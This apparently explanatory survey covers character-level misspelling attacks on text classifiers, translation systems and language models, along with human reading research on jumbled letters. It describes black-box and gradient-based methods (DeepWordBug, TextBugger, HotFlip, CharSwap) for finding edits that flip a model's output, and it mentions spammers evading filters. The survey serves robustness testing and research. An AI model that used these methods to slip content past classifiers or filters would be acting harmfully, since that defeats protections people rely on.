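# Character-Level Perturbations as Meaning-Preserving Attacks on Text Models

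## What is a meaning-preserving spelling attack?

A character-level perturbation changes individual letters in a text by swapping two, deleting one, adding one, or replacing one with another. For example, swapping two letters in the film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" turns "beautiful" into "beuatiful", but a person still reads the review as praise. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) report in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* that a sentiment classifier (a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative) labelled the original positive and the misspelled version negative. Leaving the "o" out of "downbeat" had the same effect.

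Spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters while keeping their emails readable, and people living under internet censorship do much the same. Researchers later adopted this technique to test models. If a misspelling preserves the meaning, the correct answer stays the same, so any change in the model's answer must come from a flaw in the model. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive language models are to the wording of their prompts, found that typos and spacing changes still lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it covered by several points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as models with freely downloadable weights.

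### From images to text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed to make a model err, even though the correct output remains the same. The idea comes from image recognition, where an attacker can slightly change all the numbers that represent an image. The attacker sets a limit ε and searches for an image x̂ that satisfies ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original. The attacker can make ε so small that the two images look identical, which leaves no dispute about whether the correct label is still the same.

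The smallest possible change to a text is a whole character, which a reader can see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable, which leaves open what should count as an adversarial example in text. One can count changed letters, but there is no agreed way to measure how close two sentences are in meaning, and that problem is a research field of its own.

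Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a criterion for attacks on models that turn one text into another, such as translation systems. The perturbation has to preserve the meaning of the input text (the source side) and destroy the meaning of the output text (the target side). A good system should translate or rewrite two sentences with the same meaning into outputs that also share a meaning, so if the outputs differ in meaning, the system is at fault.

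The test for a successful attack must require the altered source sentence to keep its original meaning. Otherwise, a lower translation score doesn't show that the system made an error. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", the translation changes too, and its score against a reference translation of the original sentence falls. By the score alone, the attack succeeded, but the system correctly translated a sentence with the opposite meaning.

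When Michel and colleagues let an attack replace any word of the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") with any other word, it inserted "construisant" ("building"). When they allowed only misspellings made by swapping letters, the attack produced "Puorquoi faire cela ?", which a French reader can correct at a glance. They also misspelled three words in a longer French sentence about people putting money back into lawsuits. The translation system had produced a clumsy but complete English sentence from the original, but it returned the French phrase "de plus" for the misspelled version.

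Letter swaps do not always meet the criterion. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped characters in school mathematics problems. On problems they had solved before the change, four language models went wrong in 77 percent of cases when a swap hit a numeral, and in 33 percent otherwise. Swapping the digits of a numeral usually produces another valid numeral, as when 48 becomes 84, so some of those errors could be correct answers to a different problem.

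For classifiers, researchers often settle for less than full preservation of meaning. A perturbation is label-preserving if the correct answer to one particular task stays the same. Change "beautiful" to "bountiful" and the review describes the film differently, but it is still positive. (The two conditions can also come apart the other way. Morris and colleagues give the case of a classifier that tells Modern from Early Modern English: replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct label.)

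Morris and colleagues list four conditions that an attacker may want to meet, depending on the attacker and the target: keep the meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in its characters, and avoid arousing suspicion. In their scheme, misspelling attacks give up grammatical correctness and aim for the other three, and they keep the meaning as long as readers can correct the misspellings. This is a usable working definition, and it makes preservation of meaning depend on readers. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a study of word-replacement attacks, makes a related distinction between validity (people still give the text its right label) and naturalness (people do not suspect that anyone has altered it). "Beuatiful" is plainly valid, but whether it looks natural depends on whether readers expect typos where it appears, as they would in a chat message.

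### The kinds of edit

A single word can show the usual edits. The examples of swapping, scrambling and hitting a neighbouring key come from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). The deletion and insertion examples follow the rules of Pruthi and colleagues.

| Edit | Rule | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Internal swap | exchange two adjacent letters, leaving the first and last in place | nosie |
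| Middle scramble | shuffle everything between the first and last letters | nisoe |
| Full scramble | shuffle all the letters | iones |
| Deletion | leave out an inner letter | noie |
| Insertion | add a letter inside the word | noirse |
| Neighbouring-key substitution | replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard | noide |

The choice of letter matters as much as the type of edit. Deleting the "i" from "noise" instead of the "s" produces "nose". This is a real-word error, meaning that the misspelling is itself a word, so readers can't detect it from the spelling alone.

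Most attacks add restrictions of this sort to keep the text readable. Based on reading experiments with jumbled words, Pruthi and colleagues edit only inner letters and skip very common words and words shorter than four letters. But terms are used loosely. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their swap with both "porblem" for "problem", which swaps inner letters, and "meltde" for "melted", which moves the last letter. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) found no agreed definition even of "misspelling", so it is worth checking which edits each study allowed before comparing results.

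What counts as a "character" also varies by script. Korean writing combines several letters, called jamo, into each syllable block, and people type the jamo one by one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a typo can turn a block into a different valid syllable or leave a stray jamo. A test that replaces whole blocks misses the errors that Korean typists make.

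### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the standard measure of how far a misspelling is from the original. NIST's *Levenshtein distance* (2019) defines it as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The calculation compares the strings from the left. If the first letters match, it moves on to the rest of both strings. If they differ, the distance is one plus the smallest distance that remains after substituting the letter, deleting it, or inserting the other string's letter before it. When one string runs out, each letter left in the other adds one.

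*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives some small examples. "Hello" and "Helo" are at distance 1 because deleting one "l" turns the first into the second. "Hello" and "Haloo" are at distance 2 because two letters have to be replaced, the "e" with "a" and the second "l" with "o".

An adjacent swap also counts as two edits, though it may feel like one slip. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same length but differ in two positions, where one has "au" and the other has "ua". One substitution can fix only one of those positions, and one insertion or deletion would make the lengths unequal. Two edits are enough, because deleting the "a" gives "beutiful" and inserting it after the "u" gives "beuatiful".

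The University of Waterloo's *Damerau-Levenstein Distance* describes a variant that also counts swapping two characters as one operation, so "beuatiful" is one step from "beautiful". The variant goes back to Damerau's 1964 article *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors*, about a program that looked up unknown words by assuming each had at most one error: a wrong, missing or extra letter, or two letters transposed. In a test on garbled text, the program correctly identified over 95 percent of such errors.

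The difference matters because attackers use edit distance in place of ε. Abad Rocamora and colleagues fix a number k and consider every string within k edits of the original. If the model gives all of them the same label as the original, it is k-robust at that input; any string with a different label counts as an adversarial example. This definition is exact, but it does not include meaning. It depends on the assumption that a few edits leave the meaning intact, which is often true and sometimes badly false. With k = 1 under Levenshtein distance, the harmless misspelling "beuatiful" is not allowed, but changing "he is now well" to "he is not well" is.

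(Some papers count edits in words. Michel and colleagues describe an input with three changed words as at most three edits from the original. If each change is a letter swap, that can come to six edits by Levenshtein's count.)

### What the model receives, and how researchers score it

Software splits text into tokens, the units a model reads. Depending on the model, a token is a word, a piece of a word, a character or a byte. A model that reads whole words has a fixed vocabulary, and many such models replace every word outside it (an out-of-vocabulary word) with the same placeholder. "Beuatiful" and "dwnbeat" then become identical to the model, which loses the letters a person could still use to recognize each word. Models that read smaller pieces receive the letters of the misspelled word, though in unfamiliar groupings.

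Scoring a classifier is easy because its label is either right or wrong. The usual score for translation is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation, and it penalizes translations that are too short. Only exact matches count, so a good translation that uses different words from the reference can score poorly.

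Misspellings can be synthetic, meaning they are generated by a rule like the edits in the table, or natural, meaning people made them. Belinkov and Bisk collected natural errors from Wikipedia edit histories, language learners' writing and similar records, then replaced each word in their test texts with a recorded error wherever they had one. Sperduti and Moreo prefer to call this "hybrid" noise, since the errors are real but a program decided where to put them. The French errors are largely wrong accents, homophones and verb endings, and it is less clear that all of these preserve meaning than it is for letter swaps.

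### Random noise and deliberate search

A tester can scatter misspellings at random, which requires no access to the model, or search for the one that does the most harm. How effective the search is depends on the tester's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the tester has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes are likely to push it towards an error. In a black-box attack, the tester can only submit texts and observe the outputs.

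Random testing measures average behaviour. Belinkov and Bisk made one swap in every word of four letters or more, and the BLEU score of a French-to-English system fell from 42.5 to 10.5. Zhu and colleagues altered far less text, with one letter-level change per word in a tenth of the words. With swaps, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning off, fell from 90.8 to 85.8 percent across four reasoning benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues describe such losses as the expected effect of ordinary typing noise.

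Pruthi and colleagues measure the worst case. Let A(s) be the set of allowed perturbations of a sentence s, C the classifier and y the correct label. Robustness is then

R = E_s [ min over s′ in A(s) of 1(C(s′) = y) ]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not, and E_s is the average over sentences. Because of the minimum, a sentence counts as a success only if the classifier gets every allowed version of it right. Under this test one well-chosen edit per sentence took BERT, a widely used language model of the time, from 90.3 percent accuracy to 45.8. Other papers report the attack success rate, the share of correctly handled inputs for which the search finds a perturbation that works.

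The two kinds of test can give very different accuracy figures for the same model. The 60-character film review above has at most about 3,400 neighbours at one edit, according to a bound derived by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, if new characters are limited to lower-case letters and spaces. If a model errs on one in a thousand of these neighbours, and at the same rate for every other review, random testing gives an accuracy of 99.9 percent. An exhaustive search gives an accuracy of zero, because it finds the three or so neighbours of each review that the model gets wrong. The random figure suits careless typists, and the searched figure suits spammers.

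The assumption that the allowed edits preserve meaning also matters more when an attack searches for edits than when it makes them at random. If a few of the allowed edits do change what the sentence says, random noise will seldom hit them, but a search for changed outputs will tend to find them, because they are the edits that should change the output. Morris and colleagues found something similar with an attack that replaces words with synonyms. Its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent once they tightened its limits until human judges agreed that the meaning survived, and screened out new grammatical errors.

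## How well do people read words with misplaced letters?

An attacker who swaps letters relies on readers to recognize the original words. Much of what people believe about this skill comes from a message that circulated on the internet in September 2003. Its unknown author credited "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" with the finding that the order of a word's letters "deosn't mttaer" as long as the first and last ones are in the right place. The whole message was jumbled in this way, and people could still read it, which seemed to support the claim.

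### The Cambridge message

Matt Davis, who studies language at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, heard of the message when a journalist asked one of his colleagues for its source. He knew of nobody in the city doing such research. He put up a web page about the science behind the message and later traced the original demonstration to Graham Rawlinson, who had written a PhD thesis at the University of Nottingham 27 years earlier.

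Rawlinson (1976), in *The Significance of Letter Position in Word Recognition*, ran 16 experiments (about 36 counting variations) on adults and children. In one condition he kept the first and last letters of each word and shuffled the rest, which is the rule in the message. In others he kept the first two and last two letters, or only the first four, or replaced letters with x's instead of shuffling them. He concluded that people identify the middle letters of a word largely regardless of position, so they can recognize a word from enough of the right letters in the wrong places.

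Rawlinson tried to publish these findings, but reviewers rejected his papers. In 1999 he described the thesis in a letter to *New Scientist*, recalling that shuffling middle letters had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding, and that one fast reader had noticed only four or five errors on a whole page. The message may well come from that letter, though nobody knows who wrote the message. Rawlinson's claim was narrower than the message's because it was about whether skilled readers understood the text, not how long they took to read it.

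Davis found some truth in the message. People often overlook misspellings of this kind, and moving the inner letters does less harm than moving the outer ones. He cites McCusker, Gough and Bias (1981) on words that appear on a screen very briefly: people detect the outer letters more easily than the middle ones, and when they get the position of middle letters wrong, they tend to transpose them. But the order of the middle letters does matter, or nobody could tell "salt" from "slat". To make the point he took three sentences from one day's BBC news and jumbled them all by the rule in the message. They begin:

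1. A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont near the UN haduqertares
2. Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes
3. A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet

The first is about a vehicle that exploded at a police checkpoint, the second about council tax increases that have squeezed incomes, and the third about a doctor who has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient. Davis expected readers to find each one harder than the last, but he didn't measure this. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because in the first sentence he kept each letter in its own half of the word. Still, keeping the first and last letters in place is not enough to make a text readable, as readers who got stuck on "magltheuansr" (manslaughter) will have found.

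So why was the original so easy? Davis lists several features that helped:

- Words of two or three letters cannot change under the rule, and a four-letter word can only have its two middle letters swapped.
- Most of these short words are function words such as "the" and "and", so the grammar of the sentence survives. In the sentence that ends "raed it wouthit porbelm", 8 of the 15 words have their normal spelling.
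- Many of the changes swap neighbouring letters. "Porbelm" is easier than "pborlem".
- None of the jumbled words happens to be another real word.
- The jumbled words often still sound roughly like the originals ("toatl" rather than "ttaol").
- The text is predictable, so a reader can guess many words from the ones before.

The text also breaks the rule slightly, probably by accident. "Iprmoetnt" contains an "e" that "important" lacks, and no reordering of "rscheearch" gives "research" or "researcher". Such slips are common in these demonstrations. Stollznow's *Sramcbled wrods* gives a jumbled first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 as a hard-to-read sentence that follows the rule, but its first word, "Salhal", has one letter too many for "Shall".

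When the same jumbled letters could spell several words, even a skilled reader cannot be certain which one was meant. Davis quotes an example by Clive Tooth, "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could be about sherpas with pitons and plates, shapers with points and pleats, or seraphs with pintos and petals.

### What a swap costs

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, measured the effect by tracking the eye movements of thirty University of Durham students as each read eighty sentences. They swapped letters in every content word (a noun, verb or the like) of more than four letters, about 40 percent of all words. The swaps were inside the word, at its end or at its beginning.

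| Place of the swap | "problem" becomes | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Inside | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, so the readers of jumbled text stopped more often and for longer. They also went back more: 15 percent of fixations were regressions to earlier text in normal sentences, against 21.5 percent when the swaps were at the beginning of words. (The manuscript gives the loss for inside swaps as 12 percent, but its own speeds work out at 11 percent, which is also the figure that Davis quotes.)

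These are averages over whole sentences, in which most words were intact. If the altered words accounted for the entire delay, each swap inside a word delayed the reader by about 0.07 seconds, and each swap at the beginning by about a third of a second. Rayner and colleagues think their percentages underestimate the true slowdown, since they left the other words unaltered.

The students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, but half of them said they had not understood a few words. This seems more worrying than the loss of speed for the claim that swaps preserve meaning, because a slow reader can still arrive at the right meaning. A reader who misses a word may answer the question correctly just from the gist of the sentence.

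Replacing letters disrupts reading much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues summarise a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser in which replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones ("pncblem") doubled reading time and replacing them with dissimilar ones ("prkylem") tripled it. The results were the same for letters at the end of the word. At the beginning, similar letters ("qroblem") multiplied reading time by 2.5 and dissimilar ones ("fyoblem") by four. Comprehension also suffered, except when inner letters were replaced with similar-looking ones.

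Most of these examples replace two letters, so a typical attack that replaces one should disrupt reading less. Even so, edit distance can miss large differences in how hard perturbed words are to read. "Porblem" and "prkylem" are both two Levenshtein edits from "problem", but the first kind of change slows reading by about a tenth, while the second triples reading time.

Christianson, Johnson and Rayner found that swapping two inner letters makes a word harder to read when the swap crosses the boundary between two morphemes, the meaningful parts of a word, than when it stays within one. For example, "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine" because its swap crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine", while the other swap stays within "shine". An attack that picks inner letters at random will produce both kinds of swap.

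Later experiments support the ranking by position. White, Johnson, Liversedge and Rayner (2008) reported that letter swaps disrupted eye movements most at the beginning of words, less at the end, and least inside, while comprehension stayed good. Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, adapted the sentences from that study for 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over. Both groups showed the same order. Readers took about 0.4 seconds longer per sentence with end swaps than with inside swaps, and nearly half a second longer with beginning swaps than with end swaps.

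Warrington and colleagues also tested understanding more directly. After the eye tracking, they gave people the sentences again and asked them to circle any word they did not understand. Of the 40 readers, 31 circled no swapped words, and nobody circled more than two. The same readers circled about nine out of ten random strings such as "eoynam", so they were taking the task seriously.

That result is better than the one from Durham, probably for several reasons. Warrington and colleagues left names unchanged and avoided swaps that crossed morpheme boundaries or produced real words. They also warned people that some letters might be mixed up, and everyone had already read the sentences once before the circling task. Someone reading a misspelled film review gets no warning, and an attacker may choose swaps less carefully.

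The older readers had more trouble than the young ones with swaps at the beginning of words, mainly when they went back to reread. In a second experiment, the software corrected each word as soon as the reader's eyes moved past it, and the difference between the age groups disappeared. Pagan, Blythe and Liversedge (2020) compared swaps among the first three letters of a word in adults and children. Exchanging the first and third letters disrupted reading the most, and exchanging the second and third disrupted it the least. Reading skill also seems to matter, since the disruption lasted longer in less skilled child readers than in skilled ones.

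The outer letters of a word matter even when every letter stays in place. *Assessing the Importance of Letter Pairs in Initial, Exterior, and Interior Positions* tested this by making pairs of letters harder to see. Reading slowed most when the pair was the first and last letter of the word. Degrading the first two letters impaired reading about as much as degrading two inner ones, so the extra difficulty caused by a swap at the beginning may have more to do with the order of those letters than with how clearly people see them.

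### Why swapped letters are easier than replaced ones

Stollznow attributes people's ability to read these words mostly to context, saying that readers predict the next word and check the prediction against what is on the page. Context must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because words with replaced letters are far harder to read than words with swapped letters, even in the same sentence. Rayner and colleagues conclude from this that readers need a word's specific letters, and that its proper form is easier to recover when letters are swapped than when they are replaced.

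Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020), in *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, propose a purely visual mechanism. They suggest that the brain compares its response to a jumbled word with its responses to known words, and that the jumbled word is easy to recognize if the first response is close to one of the others. Their model predicts how close the responses will be.

They began with single letters. People had to find one odd letter among copies of another, and the time they took showed how alike the two looked (a W is hard to find among Ns, a T is easy). From these times the researchers constructed ten artificial neurons, each with its own strength of response to every letter. A neuron's response to the pair AB is a weighted sum of its responses to A and to B:

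r_AB = w₁r_A + w₂r_B

The weights w₁ and w₂ belong to the first and second positions. Subtracting the response to BA gives the effect of a swap:

r_AB − r_BA = (w₁ − w₂)(r_A − r_B)

If the two weights were equal, AB and BA would produce identical responses. In the fitted model, the weights differed by only 0.07 on average, so a swap changes the response very little. Replacing A with another letter C changes the response by w₁(r_A − r_C), which depends on the position's full weight rather than the small difference between the two weights. The same applies to longer words, where each position has its own weight and a swap stands out most between neighbouring positions whose weights differ most.

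Agrawal and colleagues then asked people to decide whether strings of letters were words. People should be slow to reject a jumbled word that looks like the real one, and they did take longer to reject strings with swapped middle letters (such as "PENICL" for "pencil") than strings with swapped edge letters (such as "EPNCIL"). They also took longer to reject swaps than replacements. Across 450 non-words, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the speed of people's responses, compared with 0.36 for edit distance.

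The model had more adjustable parameters than edit distance, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still led by 0.56 to 0.33 when the researchers fitted both to half of the participants and tested them on the other half. A version with only five parameters scored 0.48. The model also gave the best predictions in another experiment, where people had to identify the jumbled word. This is probably the paper's most useful result for spelling attacks, because it shows that limiting edit distance is a rather poor way to limit how hard a word is to recognize.

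The evidence from brain scans is weaker. Activity in the lateral occipital region, which responds to the shapes of objects, correlated only weakly (0.16) with how similar the strings looked to people. Activity in an area that responds to written words rose with the time people needed to decide. All these experiments used isolated words or strings, so they don't measure any effect of sentence context.

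### How far this evidence supports spelling attacks

Many papers on spelling attacks cite a few of these studies to claim that the altered text stays readable. The studies support that claim for one kind of edit, swapping two adjacent inner letters in some of the longer words of an English text. Adult readers understand nearly all of the resulting text but read it about a tenth slower. All the other edits that Rayner and colleagues report on disrupt reading more.

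Attackers also use many other edits. Swaps that move the last letter, such as Zhu and colleagues' "meltde", slowed the Durham students by 26 percent. Shuffling all the inner letters of a long word can make it hard to read, as in "magltheuansr". Neighbouring-key errors replace letters, which disrupts reading more than swapping them does. The Durham reading speeds do not cover dropped or added letters, so a paper that cites them for deletions goes beyond the evidence.

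The number of words an attack alters also matters. Swapping two inside letters in one word of a film review slows a reader by perhaps 0.07 seconds, which hardly anyone would notice, so readability would be a petty objection to such an attack. But Belinkov and Bisk swapped letters in every word of four letters or more. Their text is more densely altered than anything the Durham students read, and would presumably reduce reading speed by more than 11 percent.

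These results show that dense swapping slows people down, but not that it changes the meaning. This makes a plain comparison between people and models a little unfair, because the people in these experiments could take extra time and reread difficult words, and the swaps mostly affected their speed, while a model's score records only whether its output was right.

Velan and Frost (2007), in *Cambridge University versus Hebrew University*, showed people sentences one word at a time, in quick succession so that they couldn't slow down or look back, and asked them to reproduce the words. According to Siegel-Itzkovich's newspaper report on the study, *Jumbled words more recognizable in English than Hebrew*, people got 86 percent of the words right in normal English sentences and 84 percent in sentences with swapped letters. Swapping letters inside English words therefore seems to impair reading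 only slightly, even under time pressure.

### Hebrew, Arabic and other languages

The participants in that experiment were bilingual and also did the task in Hebrew. Swapping letters lowered their Hebrew score from 81 percent to 62 percent overall, and from 84 percent to 59 percent on the altered words alone. Since the same people read both languages, the gap between the languages cannot come from one group having better readers than the other.

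Velan and Frost attribute it to how the two languages organize their words. Most Hebrew and Arabic words contain a root, usually of three consonants, that carries the core meaning. The same consonants in a different order often form another root. In Arabic, for example, k-t-b relates to writing and k-b-t to suppressing. A reader who paid little attention to letter order would keep mistaking one word for another. *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task* gives this risk as the reason why recognizing a Hebrew or Arabic word requires precise information about letter positions.

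Priming experiments show the contrast with single words. A string of letters appears for about 50 milliseconds, too briefly for people to be aware of it, and then a real word follows. In English, Perea and Lupker found that people recognize "USHER" faster after "uhser", which swaps two inner letters, than after "ushre", which swaps the last two. In Hebrew, however, Velan and Frost found in *Letter-transposition effects are not universal* that people responded more slowly to a word after seeing its root with the letters swapped.

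The structure of the word seems to matter more than the script. Hebrew also has words without a Semitic root, many of them borrowed from other languages. *The flexibility of letter-position flexibility*, an eye-movement study, found that misplaced letters dramatically disrupted the reading of words with Semitic structure but disrupted the reading of other words much less.

In Arabic, swapping letters within a word can slow readers more than showing them unrelated letters. *Parafoveal processing of orthographic, morphological, and semantic information during reading Arabic* describes an experiment in which people briefly saw an altered version of a word at the edge of their vision before their eyes reached it. Swaps that formed another real root delayed reading more than an unrelated preview did, while swaps that formed a meaningless root delayed it about as much.

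Maltese is also a Semitic language, but it uses the Latin alphabet and writes out its vowels. In the rapid reading task, Maltese-English bilinguals reproduced words with swapped root letters as accurately as intact words. The difficulty in Hebrew may therefore depend on combining roots with a script that leaves out most vowels. Boudelaa tested Arabic-English bilinguals and found that first seeing a word with swapped letters reliably sped up recognition of the correct word in both languages, which suggests that experience with English can make people more flexible about letter order in Arabic.

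It is safer for testers to assume that the English results do not carry over to Hebrew or Arabic until someone has checked with readers of those languages. Swapping two inner letters in every long word is a mild edit in English, but in Hebrew it causes fluent readers to fail to recognize many of the altered words. A model that gets those words wrong may be doing no worse than they do.

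## How are the letters to change chosen?

A good robustness test finds edits that barely hinder readers but cause the model to make mistakes. In English, swapping two inner letters of one long word barely hinders readers. But even a short review allows dozens of such swaps, and most don't change the model's answer, so testers need a way to find the ones that do. Methods differ in how many altered texts they submit to the model and which edits they allow. A method with looser limits will usually succeed more often, but its successes are weaker evidence that the model fails on text people can still read.

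### Misspelling the most important words

The simplest methods estimate which words the model relies on and then misspell those. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, built one called DeepWordBug, which needs only the model's outputs. Let F be the classifier's confidence in its original label. For the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", they propose four scores:

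- **Replace-1:** F(the sentence) − F(the sentence with the out-of-vocabulary placeholder instead of "favorite")
- **Temporal head:** F("This is definitely my favorite") − F("This is definitely my")
- **Temporal tail:** F("favorite restaurant") − F("restaurant")
- **Combined:** the head score plus λ times the tail score, with λ set by the tester

The head score takes little computation for a recurrent network, because the network processes a text word by word and gives an output after every word in a single pass.

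DeepWordBug then works down the ranking and makes one random edit in each word (a swap, a substitution, a deletion or an insertion). It stops when the total edit distance reaches a set limit, and does not check before then whether the label has changed. Against a classifier that takes whole words as input, the type of edit made little difference, because the classifier replaces almost any misspelled word with the same placeholder. Swaps did somewhat worse because each one counts as two units of edit distance.

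Gao and colleagues set the limit at 30. The accuracy of a word-reading network at classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative fell from 95.5 to 36.2 percent when they chose words by the combined score, but only to 93.9 percent when they chose words at random. The choice of words therefore accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The altered texts also lowered the accuracy of other networks trained for the same tasks, from around 90 percent to between 20 and 50 percent.

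Thirty edits is a lot, though. The Amazon reviews average 83 words, so one substitution per word alters more than a third of them. The news items in another of the tests average 41 words, which means that the same limit allows misspellings in about three words out of four. The readers in the Durham experiment had to cope with far less than that. (Random edits under this limit lowered accuracy on the news items by only about one point, which is hard to square with the loss of three quarters of the words.)

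DeepWordBug has no rule against turning one real word into another, such as "form" into "from". Gao and colleagues also argue that a misspelling will rarely be another real word, because there are about 8 billion strings of seven letters and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. This reasoning would hold only for random strings, whereas misspellings are close neighbours of real words, and real words, especially short ones, have other real words as neighbours.

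TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name, chooses the edit as well as the word. For long texts it first ranks the sentences by how confidently the classifier gives each one, on its own, the label of the whole text. Within a sentence, it scores each word by deleting it and measuring how far the confidence falls. It then tries up to five changes to the top word:

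1. insert a space, if the word has fewer than six letters ("aw ful")
2. delete an inner letter ("clichs")
3. swap two adjacent inner letters ("fooilsh")
4. replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish")
5. replace the whole word with one of similar meaning

For each word, TextBugger keeps the change that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label, then moves on to the next word. It stops when the label changes, or fails if an automatic similarity score between the new text and the original drops too low.

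On long film reviews, TextBugger made Amazon's sentiment service mislabel every review it had originally labelled correctly, while altering 1.2 percent of the words. DeepWordBug succeeded on 68.1 percent of the reviews and altered 10 percent of the words. TextBugger also did better on the nine other sentiment systems that Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller number of changed words to TextBugger's testing of possible edits, whereas DeepWordBug picks one at random. The fifth change, which replaces the whole word, may also have helped, so TextBugger's success rates reflect both character-level perturbations and word replacement.

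When Li and colleagues altered a random tenth of the words, fewer than 3 percent of the attacks succeeded against any of their own three classifiers. TextBugger, which searches for the words to change, succeeded on 80 to 95 percent of texts when it had full access to those classifiers.

### Estimating the damage from gradients

Testing edits one at a time takes many queries. A tester with access to the model's parameters can estimate the effect of all possible substitutions at once. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) did this for a classifier that reads characters.

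Such a classifier represents each character as a list of numbers with one entry per letter of the alphabet. The entry for the letter in the text is 1 and the rest are 0. Changing "d" to "P" therefore means setting the "d" entry to 0 and the "P" entry to 1. Let J be the model's loss, a number that rises as its confidence in the correct label falls. The gradient gives the rate at which J changes with each entry, so the estimated effect of the substitution is

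change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x(P) − ∂J/∂x(d)

where x(P) and x(d) are the two entries at that place in the text. If, to invent some numbers, the derivative is 1.5 for "P" and −0.5 for "d", the loss should rise by about 2. One run of the model forwards and one backwards provides the derivatives for every letter at every place. Measuring the effects exactly would take a separate run for each possible substitution, or about 14,000 runs for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

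Using the gradient is faster but somewhat less accurate, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a letter is not a small change to the numbers that represent the text. HotFlip also handles insertions and deletions clumsily, treating each as a chain of substitutions that shifts every later letter in the word by one place.

Ebrahimi and colleagues use a beam search to combine several edits. The search keeps the ten most promising altered texts, extends each with further edits, and repeats until the classifier errs or the edits reach 10 percent of the characters. They allow an edit only if the new word is not in the vocabulary, which rules out most edits that turn one real word into another.

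In one example, the classifier assigned a news item about Soweto's hundredth birthday to world news with 57 percent confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made it choose science and technology with 95 percent confidence. This example isn't typical. To make the classifier err with at least 50 percent confidence, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters, or about eight in an item of 200. It succeeded on more than 90 percent of items even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors made with at least 90 percent confidence.

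They also checked whether people could still sort the altered items by topic. Participants' median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the originals and 85.71 percent on the altered items. This is good evidence that the edits preserved the label, but weaker evidence that they preserved the meaning, since a reader can recognize a sports report without understanding every word. "MooP" also replaces a letter, which slows readers much more than a swap does.

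HotFlip's letter gradients need a model that takes single characters as input. When a model reads whole words, there is no entry for a single letter, so Michel and colleagues apply the same idea to the vectors of numbers that represent words. They look for the place i and the replacement word ŵ that maximize

(**ŵ** − **w**ᵢ)ᵀ ∇L

Here **w**ᵢ is the vector of the current word at position i, **ŵ** is the vector of its replacement, and ∇L is the gradient of the attacker's loss L with respect to **w**ᵢ. To a first-order approximation, the loss after the replacement is the old loss plus this product. The old loss is the same for every candidate, so the product is enough to rank them.

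For a translation system, L is the sum over the words of the correct translation of

log(1 − p(yₜ | x̂, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

where x̂ is the altered source sentence and p is the probability that the system gives to the correct next word yₜ after producing the earlier ones correctly. The sum rises as the correct words become less probable.

With no further limits, this search can put any word in the vocabulary anywhere, which is how "construisant" got into the French question in the first chapter's example. The CharSwap version permits only misspellings, which it makes by a fixed rule:

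1. If the word has more than three letters, swap two adjacent inner letters at random.
2. If the result is still in the model's vocabulary, try again, up to a set number of times.
3. If no swap works, or the word is too short, repeat its last letter until the result is out of the vocabulary.

So "directement" becomes "dierctement", and the three-letter "Ils" ("they") becomes "Ilss". By this rule the English word "noon" would become "noonn", because swapping its inner letters changes nothing. The vocabulary check is useful because it rejects "from" as a misspelling of "form", but it may have a small gap. If the swaps accumulate, as the published code suggests, "form" could turn into "from" on the last attempt and then into "fromm", which a reader would correct to "from" instead of "form".

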